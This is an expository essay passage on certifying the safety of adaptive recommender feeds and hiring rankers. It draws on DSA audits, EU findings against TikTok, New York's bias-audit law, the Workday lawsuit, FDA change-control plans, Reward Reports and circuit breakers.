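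A platform must also carry out a risk assessment before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Facebook's 2018 change to its feed would probably have qualified. Ordinary retraining probably does not, because it adds no feature. A change to a ranking weight is harder to classify. A platform could call the change routine even if it reordered the whole feed, as the heavier weight on copied links did in the earlier example.

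An independent auditor examines the platform's compliance once a year, at the platform's expense. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

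A yearly audit suits financial accounts better than feeds. If a platform retrains its feed every week, the audit covers about 52 models, all of which may be out of date when the report appears. The auditor also gives an opinion on whether the platform met its legal duties, chiefly whether it assessed and reduced its risks properly. A positive opinion does not establish that self-harm content stayed below any particular level.

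Outside researchers can check some of what auditors miss. Tele.Síntese's *Comissão Europeia diz que TikTok e Meta violaram Lei de Serviços Digitais* reports that new rules from 29 October 2025 opened non-public platform data to researchers who have a national regulator's approval and are studying risks that the DSA covers. In principle, these researchers could request the scores and model versions that scripted accounts and donated data cannot provide.

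In practice, access has been worse. A few days before those rules took effect, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. Tele.Síntese adds that complicated procedures left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. These gaps especially harm research on feedback, which needs an unbroken record of what people saw and what they did next.

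### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding about the feedback loop in TikTok's recommendations. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the algorithm recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this the "rabbit hole effect" and says it can harm the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults.

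Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission thinks TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm could draw users into loops of repeated exposure. The Commission also thinks the safeguards are ineffective, because measures to diversify the feed don't reduce this exposure enough. The "not interested" button may not change the feed much, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests.

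The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can now respond, and a final decision against it could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

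The Commission can check the claim about viewing time against TikTok's code and logs. It is much harder to establish whether repeated exposure has made users ill, for the same reasons that trials of feeds are difficult. But the DSA covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so the Commission only has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that TikTok did too little about it, not that the feed caused anybody's eating disorder. This makes enforcement possible where the science is unsettled, but a finding for or against TikTok would not establish how harmful the feed is or certify it as safe.

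The proposed remedy might help less than the Commission hopes. If the feed stopped using viewing time, it would still learn from likes and searches, and a teenager preoccupied with dieting may like dieting clips or ask for more. Ranking by stated preference also had mixed results in the study by Milli and colleagues. Regular testing seems more promising, but it would need a stated measure and limit. Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that "addictive design", a related concern in these cases, also lacks a precise definition.

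This was the third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, announced in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The second, in July, covered children's privacy and safety. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that an EU official accepted that the November case targets TikTok's engagement-based business model.

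The November finding came more than two years after the investigation began, and a system retrained weekly would have gone through over a hundred models in that time. The case against X was also slow. The Commission opened proceedings in 2023 and imposed the first fine under the DSA in December 2025, £104 million according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. Such cases can change how a company designs its feed, but they are too slow to catch a dangerous update.

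The EU also plans to require companies to make their platforms safe before children use them, according to Khaleej Times. The proposal would ban under-13s and require supervised access until 15. In the United States, pressure on feeds comes largely through the courts. TikTok avoided a trial in September by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers.

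### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closest to requiring the impact ratio in our safety claim. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

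The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, although it may then be sued under other laws. The audit also omits age and disability. An auditor may use pooled data from several employers, which can hide problems in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data.

Retraining does not trigger a new audit. The operator of the ranker that is retrained weekly could audit one model in January and use 51 later versions before the next audit was due.

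Many tools fall entirely outside New York City's rules, which cover a score only if it is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule human judgement. The recruiters at Jobindex could ignore the algorithm's list, so a similar tool in New York would probably not be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply to its tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Matias and colleagues report that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool or may have decided that the rules did not cover it. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart from violations. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because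 an audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

Enforcement has not filled the gap. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But when the New York State Comptroller audited enforcement in December 2025, the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them and almost never know how it treated other applicants.

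### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can also go to court. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in federal court in California. He and the other plaintiffs say its tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Their main theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2025 to stop relying on this theory, but private plaintiffs can still use it.

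The case has so far been about who may sue whom, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join the case as a group. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, as CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports. One claim is that the software uses proxies for disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history. She also held that California's law could apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

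The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger groups. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that the tools rely on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic for every employer, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether that logic discriminates.

Workday opposed the class action on 10 November 2026, in filings summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says the proposed groups would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The case concerns three features. Workday says two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also asks the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored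 most of them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

A certifier would also have to decide the question raised by this dispute, whether there is a single system to judge. The pymetrics data, though from another vendor, suggest that both sides are partly right. Adverse impact varied between positions, which supports looking at jobs separately. But the same people were rejected by different employers more often than expected by chance, which suggests that a shared vendor can have a common effect.

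One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks because it relies on reports of rejection, and most applicants for any job get rejected. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from the nearly 500 that had not. If employers without the feature interviewed 5% of older applicants and employers with it interviewed 3%, nearly everyone in both groups would report rejection or silence, even though the feature had cut older applicants' chances of an interview by 40%. Only older applicants' selection rates could reveal the difference, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages.

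### State rules on employment algorithms

Some states have made it easier to hold employers responsible. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants and employees about its use. Such rules apply to whichever version of a model made the decision, so they still apply after an update. But they work only after someone has suffered harm and can show it.

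California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, give employers a reason to keep testing for bias. A court or agency considering a discrimination claim can take into account the quality, scope and recency of an employer's tests, so a two-year-old test of a ranker that the operator retrains every week should carry little weight. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

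California's privacy regulations require larger businesses to assess the risks of using automated tools for important decisions, including hiring. A business has to review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. A change is material if it creates or increases a harm, or weakens a safeguard. This is a better trigger for adaptive algorithms than the EU's, because it depends on the effect of a change rather than on whether the company planned it. But the business has to measure the effect first.

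Colorado took an approach closer to the EU's in its 2024 AI statute, which legislators postponed before it took effect. The original text exempted changes resulting from continued learning if the company had determined them in advance and included them in its first impact assessment.

California legislators have also proposed rules for the people who verify AI systems. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. A register may make auditors more trustworthy, but neither proposal required employers or platforms to commission an audit. A recommender or hiring tool could therefore have stayed outside both schemes unless another law required an audit.

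### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Approval rules can also discourage makers of medical software from fixing known weaknesses, because a company that improves a scan-reading program may need the FDA's permission to release the new version. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which a company submits with its application to sell a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the planned changes without a new application.

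The FDA's final guidance on AI software, issued in December 2024, divides a company's plan for modifying its software into three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the performance a new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together. The guidance recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific, testable changes. A change outside the plan will usually need a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

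A hypothetical program examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its plan allows retraining on images from new cameras, as long as the company can show with 95% confidence that the program finds at least 85% of diseased eyes. The company tests each update on 400 diseased eyes that specialists have diagnosed and that played no part in training. If an update finds 360 of them (90%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%, and the company can release it. If another finds 348 (87%), the lower end of the interval is about 84%, so the company has to keep the old version.

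The FDA's procedure resembles the update gates in the previous section, but a regulator approves the test and the limit before the company knows the results. The AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but for a hiring tool the company approves its own plan. Meeting the FDA's requirements is therefore much stronger evidence of safety.

A feed can't be tested in the same way as software that detects eye disease. The software's prediction doesn't change whether an eye is diseased, and a specialist can usually confirm the diagnosis. But if a teenager becomes depressed after three months of dieting clips, no examination can establish whether the feed caused it, because nobody knows how the same teenager would have felt with another feed. A randomised trial can estimate an average effect, but that takes months, and the estimate applies only to the version the researchers tested.

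Old test data also remain useful for the eye program, because an update does not change the photographs. But teenagers respond to changes in their feed, so data from the old dieting feed could not show that the new model would break the limit. A plan for a feed would have to include a test on real users after release, with a way to reverse the update quickly. A medical company may plan a few updates a year, but a platform that retrains every week would need a much stricter standard for each update to keep the yearly risk of error low.

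The selective labels problem also arises in medicine. If doctors biopsy only the moles that a program flags, they may never find the cancers it misses, so the program will look more accurate than it is. A medical company can avoid this by testing the program on patients who all had a biopsy, but an employer cannot hire every applicant to see who would have done well.

A regulator could approve a plan under which the operator of a hiring system tests each new ranker on recent applications and releases it only if women's impact ratio is high enough. Calculating that ratio does not require knowing who would have been a good employee. The operator could not test a claim that the ranker picks the best candidates in the same way, because it does not know how the people it rejected would have performed. For feeds, a plan could cover quantities that the platform can count, such as how many minors'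 accounts received repeated self-harm videos last week, but not whether those minors would have been happier without them.

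## What a safety certificate would have to contain

A safety certificate has to set out the claim, the conditions under which it holds, the evidence for it, and what the operator must do if it turns out to be false. It also needs a plan for updates, but that plan is not enough on its own, even if a regulator has approved it. None of the rules in the previous section requires a certificate like this for a hiring tool or a feed. The draft below is for our example résumé ranker, which receives applications from about 200 women and 200 men a week.

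### A certificate for the résumé ranker

| Part | Entry | Supporting evidence | Weakest link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | In every version, women's impact ratio stays at or above 0.8 for twelve months, with 95% confidence | Selection rates for each version | Recruiters' later choices are outside the claim |
| Operating envelope | One employer, software jobs, women 40% to 60% of applicants, no new data sources | Two years of past applications | Changes that nobody thought to list |
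| Permitted updates | Retraining with the same inputs and type of model, if the new version passes a set test | Results on new applicants | Too few applicants for frequent updates |
| Evidence | A trial on randomly chosen vacancies and a registered forecast | Trial results and the forecaster's past scores | Reactions to versions that don't exist yet |
| Monitoring | A running test on real selections | Logs that link each decision to a version | Months of delay before it detects a small breach |
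| Stopping triggers | An alarm from the running test, or a weekly ratio below 0.5 | Rehearsed halts | No working fallback |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or as soon as conditions leave the envelope | The speed of past changes | Faster change in future |
| Redress | Notice to applicants and human review within two weeks | Test complaints and checks on random rejections | Applicants who don't know they have grounds to complain |

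The claim has to specify which decisions it covers. At Jobindex, women's ratio was about 0.70 among the algorithm's top picks but 0.85 among the people recruiters contacted after examining its list. If operators could choose between such figures afterwards, they would pick the better one. The draft covers the people the ranker puts forward, because the operator controls that step. It doesn't cover age, so a ranker could meet the limit by selecting young women and rejecting older ones.

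Like the maximum load on a lift, an operating envelope sets the limits within which the certificate applies. If women made up between 42% and 56% of applicants in every month of the past two years, the certifier has no evidence about a month in which they make up 20%. But an envelope can include only what somebody thought to measure. If applicants start rewriting their CVs with language models, the ranker's choices could change while every listed quantity stays within its range.

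Under the limits on updates, the operator in the original example could no longer retrain every week. Suppose the operator tests each update on new applicants and divides the 5% chance of error equally among the year's updates. If each new version selects 30% of men and 26% of women, a ratio of 0.87, the operator can release two updates a year, testing each on about 3,100 applicants of each sex. With a third update, every test would have to be stricter and would need about 3,700 applicants of each sex. The three tests would need 11,100 of each sex in total, but only about 10,400 apply in a year. If each version instead selects 28.5% of women, a ratio of 0.95, the operator can release nine updates a year. The operator can therefore update more often by building a ranker that stays further from the limit, but cannot update weekly in either case.

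For the trial, the employer could use the ranker on a random half of its vacancies and keep the training data separate. This would capture some of the reactions of recruiters and applicants. Others may appear only once the ranker handles every vacancy, so the certificate also needs monitoring.

The running test would take about eighteen weeks to detect a fall to 0.7 halfway through the year. The second trigger is for sudden failures. If the ranker selects 30% of men and the true ratio collapses to 0.4, the trigger has about an 85% chance of halting the ranker in the first week. If the true ratio is 0.87, the chance of a false halt is about 3% over a year. The employer also needs a fallback for when the ranker is halted. Reading 400 applications at five minutes each takes 33 hours, so an employer that has dismissed its screeners may find a reason to ignore the alarm.

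The expiry date should depend on how fast the ratio changes. The ratio for Jobindex's top picks rose by about 0.002 a month. A ranker whose ratio started at 0.85 and fell at that speed would take 25 months to reach 0.8, so a one-year certificate would be reasonable. If the ratio fell five times as fast, the certificate would be out of date after five months.

Redress can't depend only on complaints, which were rare under New York City's law. A reviewer should also examine a random sample of rejected applications, without seeing the ranker's scores. The employer could then estimate what share of rejected applicants the reviewer would have interviewed, for example 10%, which complaints would not reveal.

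### Where the same certificate fails for a feed

Suppose the claim for the video feed is that no more than one in 1,000 minors' accounts will receive ten or more self-harm videos in any week. A million accounts would provide enough data to test this. The limit would be 1,000 accounts a week, and if accounts behave independently, chance would seldom move the weekly count by more than about 60. An evaluator could therefore detect a 10% rise, or 100 accounts, within a week.

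The count may be wrong. If the platform's software recognises 70% of self-harm videos, it will recognise all ten for only about 3% of the accounts that received exactly ten (0.7¹⁰), and will undercount for the other 97%. If people respell their tags, as they did on Instagram, the feed would look even safer. A correct count would still measure only how many of these videos people received, not whether the videos harmed them.

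The envelope also fails, because a new dieting craze can change teenagers' viewing within a weekend. The envelope would have to be too wide to be useful or lapse every few weeks. The update test fails too, because old viewing logs don't show how users would react to a new feed. A certificate might have to expire after a month, before anybody could finish the trial needed to renew it.

Redress is weakest of all, because a platform cannot undo what a child has watched in the way an employer can reconsider an application. The family may also struggle to find out what the child watched. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes the case of Ian Russell, whose 14-year-old daughter Molly died. He had her phone, but technology companies took years to give a British coroner's court the data about her last months.

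### Reward Reports

To judge an update, a certifier needs to know the system's goal and the reason for the change. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that its writers keep updating for as long as the system runs. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, but the proposal also covers systems that an operator repeatedly retrains.

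A Reward Report has six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the system's relations with institutions and affected people, its technical design, its evaluation, and its maintenance. The section on purpose separates performance metrics, which designers use to train or tune the system, from oversight metrics, which someone monitors but which are not part of the reward. For the ranker, the rate at which recruiters accept its suggestions might be a performance metric, and the impact ratio for women might be an oversight metric. The designers would then have to explain why they left the impact ratio out of the reward.

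Designers also have to consider three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, a fixed rule reacts to what it observes, as when the ranker scores a new CV. In behaviour feedback, data change the rule, as when the operator retrains the ranker on recruiters' choices. In exogenous feedback, the world outside the system changes in response to it, as when colleges start coaching students to write CVs for the ranker. Designers can't build all these effects into the model, so they record which ones they left out and revisit that decision later.

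The maintenance section sets a schedule for revising the report and lists events that require an earlier revision, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to require one. A changelog records each update, the reason for it and what the designers learned from running the system. Gilbert and colleagues consider this the main difference from other documentation for machine learning.

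BlenderBot 3 is a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve through users' feedback. A report produced with its designers raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation. A certifier would want answers to all of these before approving such a system.

A Reward Report has no pass mark, and the operator normally writes it. It is useful to a certifier mainly as a dated record of what the operator knew. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) calls such reports "design receipts" that people could use in lawsuits. If an entry from March records a fall in women's ratio and the operator next acted in September, a rejected applicant would have useful evidence. But that also gives the operator's lawyers a reason to keep the March entry vague.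 A certifier should therefore check the changelog against tamper-proof records of each version.

### Minimum viable evidence

Good records don't help if research on harm arrives years after the product. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025), published in *Science*, addresses this delay. It begins with Molly Russell, whose death a London inquest attributed to depression and "the negative effects of online content". Scientists, meanwhile, were still debating whether and how such technologies cause harm.

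The University of Cambridge's account of the paper describes a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists who lack data and funds. Those scientists can't produce strong causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate. Companies facing little regulation then have little reason to pay for safety research. Products also change daily or weekly, so a study may be out of date before it is finished.

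Orben and Matias propose lowering the evidence needed to start testing a fix. Suppose it takes three years to establish that repeated dieting clips harm teenagers, and one year to test a limit on repeats. Doing one after the other takes four years. If researchers do both at once, they could have a tested limit after one year, and the test may also help show whether the clips cause harm.

The threshold could be set by panels of affected people or members of the public, or by "science courts" (groups of experts who make rapid assessments). It would be lower for a company that obstructs independent research and is not open about its own safety tests, because under a fixed threshold a company benefits from withholding the evidence that critics need. Secrecy does not prove harm, since a company may have trade secrets or users' privacy to protect. But crossing the lower threshold leads only to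 a test, so a mistake would do less harm than a wrongful ban.

Early action can still backfire, as Instagram's search restrictions may have done. That risk supports the proposal more than it counts against it, because it is a good reason to test a fix on some users before imposing it on everyone. Who runs the test is a harder problem. Outsiders can use browser extensions to reorder a feed for volunteers, but testing a full deployment requires the platform's cooperation or a legal order. The proposal would also not produce a safety certificate, because evidence that justifies testing a limit on dieting clips could be far too weak to establish that a feed with the limit is safe.

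### Circuit breakers

Some feedback moves too fast for any panel to respond. In the "flash crash" of 2010, selling by investors and selling by trading algorithms reinforced each other, and investors lost billions of dollars within minutes. Matias and Wright point to stock market circuit breakers, which limit or halt trading when prices show signs of volatile feedback. In the United States, a one-day fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day.

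The rule works even if nobody knows yet why prices fell. A feed could have a similar rule. If the share of minors' accounts receiving repeated self-harm videos doubles within a day, the platform would stop recommending videos from strangers to minors until a person has investigated. The operator would agree to the trigger and the response in advance, so that nobody has to argue about lost revenue during the emergency.

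A rule that halts a feed when exposure to harmful content doubles in a day would be harder to apply than a stock market's circuit breaker. A share price is public and immediate, but a platform has to infer exposure from its own imperfect labels. The rule also needs an absolute ceiling, because exposure that rose by 1% a day would double in ten weeks without setting off the trigger. And while a market can close for fifteen minutes, users of a halted feed will see something else. In the Facebook trial, the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one, so an operator should test the fallback as carefully as the feed it replaces.

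Platforms can already make changes quickly. According to National Technology News' *Facebook algorithms ‘should be held to account’, Nick Clegg*, Facebook kept its "exceptional" safety measures from the 2020 election in force until the president's inauguration. This resembles a circuit breaker, except that the company decided when to start and stop. A government given that power could also abuse it. Matias and Wright note that some governments shut down the whole internet during elections, which human rights advocates widely criticise. A trigger that depends on a published number and affects only one function is much harder to abuse.

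### Clegg's argument and the product-maker's reply

All these proposals place duties on operators, although users' behaviour forms half of the feedback loop. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, made the best-known argument from this fact in *You and the Algorithm* (2021, republished in full by SmartCompany). He objects to critics who portray people as powerless victims of manipulative machines. He compares a feed to a dinner for which one partner shops and the other cooks: users choose their friends, pages and groups, the algorithm arranges what they supply, and both are responsible for the result. He adds that people also share bad and polarising material on messaging apps that have no ranking algorithm.

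Matias and Wright read Clegg's argument as a claim that Facebook bears less responsibility because its predictable algorithm responds to unpredictable people. That is a fair account of where the argument leads, but Clegg also concedes that Facebook's decision makers set the algorithm's parameters, that users have little insight into how it works, and that elected institutions should make new rules.

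Clegg cites Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, which he says reduced use by 50 million hours a day, as evidence that the company does not simply chase attention. According to internal reports, the same change made the platform more toxic. A company that accepts lower engagement can still do harm if it misjudges how people will respond.

Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* disputes Clegg's assumption that users are free to make informed choices. Even if they are, a product's maker still has to account for misuse that anyone could foresee. A ladder maker, for example, knows that some customers will stand on the top step, and has to design for that or warn against it, even though misuse can reduce the maker's liability.

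In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached a similar conclusion about social media. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors found both companies had designed and operated their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of risks they knew about. They awarded $6 million to a woman who said her use of Instagram and YouTube from a young age had contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. The case concerned the apps' design, because American law protects companies from liability for what other people post. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

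MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge let the verdict stand in June. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that Meta and Google have since appealed. The jury was not unanimous and considered one woman's case, so the verdict is weak evidence about teenagers in general, but it shows that a company can be liable for a design even when the user's own behaviour contributed to the outcome.

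Helberger, Pierson and Poell (2018), in *Governing online platforms*, argue that platforms, users and public institutions share responsibility because no single party can achieve the public's goals alone. This seems right about responsibility for outcomes, but it does not follow that all three should share the burden of proof. Only the operator can randomise the feed, keep every version and count what every account received. If outcomes depend on users and algorithms together, as Clegg argues, then testing the algorithm alone is not enough, and the operator, which can test both together, should have to do so.

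Clegg's argument does justify limiting what an operator has to promise. Although a platform can't guarantee that no teenager will become depressed, it can reasonably guarantee a cap on how often it recommends self-harm videos.

### Proof before release or correction afterwards

Requiring the operator to prove safety doesn't settle when the proof is due. Demanding it before release prevents harm from bad systems but also delays good ones. The exploring hiring algorithm described earlier would have more than doubled Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews. A certifier who held back such a tool for a year would leave in place a hiring process that may be worse.

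Moderation algorithms have known problems with discrimination, but Matias and Wright point out that banning them could expose millions of people to violence and racist threats. A regulator who instead waits for harm may struggle to prove that a company deceived anyone if the company couldn't predict what its own algorithm would do.

Whether to release an algorithm before it is proven safe depends heavily on how quickly someone would notice the harm. Suppose a new ranker has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it will wrongly deny 50 people an interview every month. If it is sound, it will give interviews to five good candidates a month whom the old process would have missed. Proving it safe would take a year, so waiting would lose an average of 0.9 × 5 × 12 = 54 interviews. Releasing it immediately would lose an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 interviews for every month that the harm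 goes unnoticed. Early release is therefore better if monitoring would detect the harm within about eleven months.

This treats losing an interview as equal in weight to gaining one. If each harm counted ten times as much as each benefit, monitoring would have to succeed within about a month. The ratio should be even higher for self-harm videos, and nobody can detect the resulting illness that quickly. The case for early release is reasonable for many changes to a ranker, but poor for a feed that experiments with what vulnerable children see.

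Operators can also release a system in stages, but small tests miss some feedback, as we saw. A better first stage is a whole region or group of employers with its own training data, where people can react to the system as they would after a full launch. If the operator waits for the results before expanding, a mistake affects fewer people.

### Who should certify, and who should pay

An operator knows its system best but has an interest in passing. An outside certifier that the operator chooses and pays has a weaker form of the same interest, because it will lose business if it becomes known for refusing to certify clients. Matias and Wright say the public often rightly distrusts industry-funded research. They also say that operators and the firms that manage risks for them rarely evaluate their policies or publish the results.

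Letting operators choose which result to publish can undermine certification even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe ranker because samples are finite. An operator who hires five of them independently and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of getting an unsafe ranker passed (1 − 0.8⁵). Registering each assessment before it starts would expose this practice.

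Operators could pay for certification without choosing the certifier if they paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned certifiers at random, for a fixed fee, with a second certifier rechecking some of the cases. A regulator could instead do the certifying itself, as the FDA does for medical software, but it would need staff who understand both the statistics and the product. Another option is to certify the engineers. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* envisages algorithm designers in safety-critical fields becoming more like civil engineers, whose credentials a public authority can certify. This would give engineers some professional standing when they refuse to approve a release, though their employer would still pay their salary.

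### What applicants and viewers can contribute

Even a fully independent certifier will miss harms that the operator never recorded. The logs of a system that ranks job applicants contain no entry for a woman who stopped applying after hearing that a machine rejects everyone with a career break. They may record a blind applicant's unfinished form as a loss of interest when the page didn't work with a screen reader. On a video platform, teenagers can explain that a clip labelled as fitness advice is really about starving, months before the platform's software can detect the new code word.

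Reports of harm from users matter more when products are personalised. Consumer Reports argues that laboratory tests and population surveys tend to miss harms to small groups, because each user gets a different product. If a feed seriously harms one teenager in 10,000, a random survey of 2,000 teenagers has an 82% chance of including none of those harmed. But among five million teenage users, 500 would be harmed, and some of them or their parents might report it.

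Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, supports Orben and Matias's idea of a public "Bad if true" list. The list would record early reports of serious harm, and a problem would move up or down as evidence came in. Researchers could use the list to decide what to study, and companies could see what they might have to fix, but an entry would not confirm the harm. Reports can't show how common a problem is, since publicity or an organised campaign can multiply them. An evaluator should use them to decide what to count, then count it in the logs or in a proper sample.

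Affected people can do more than report problems. In Chicago, researchers and community organisations worked with young people formerly involved in gangs to develop an alternative to the Strategic Subjects List. Matias and Wright want affected communities to be equal partners in impact assessments. For a certificate, this could mean giving them the right to demand an early review, as Reward Reports allow, and a say in the safety claim. Statistics can help a certifier judge whether one in 1,000 accounts will receive repeated self-harm videos, but the people whose children hold those accounts should help decide whether that rate is acceptable.
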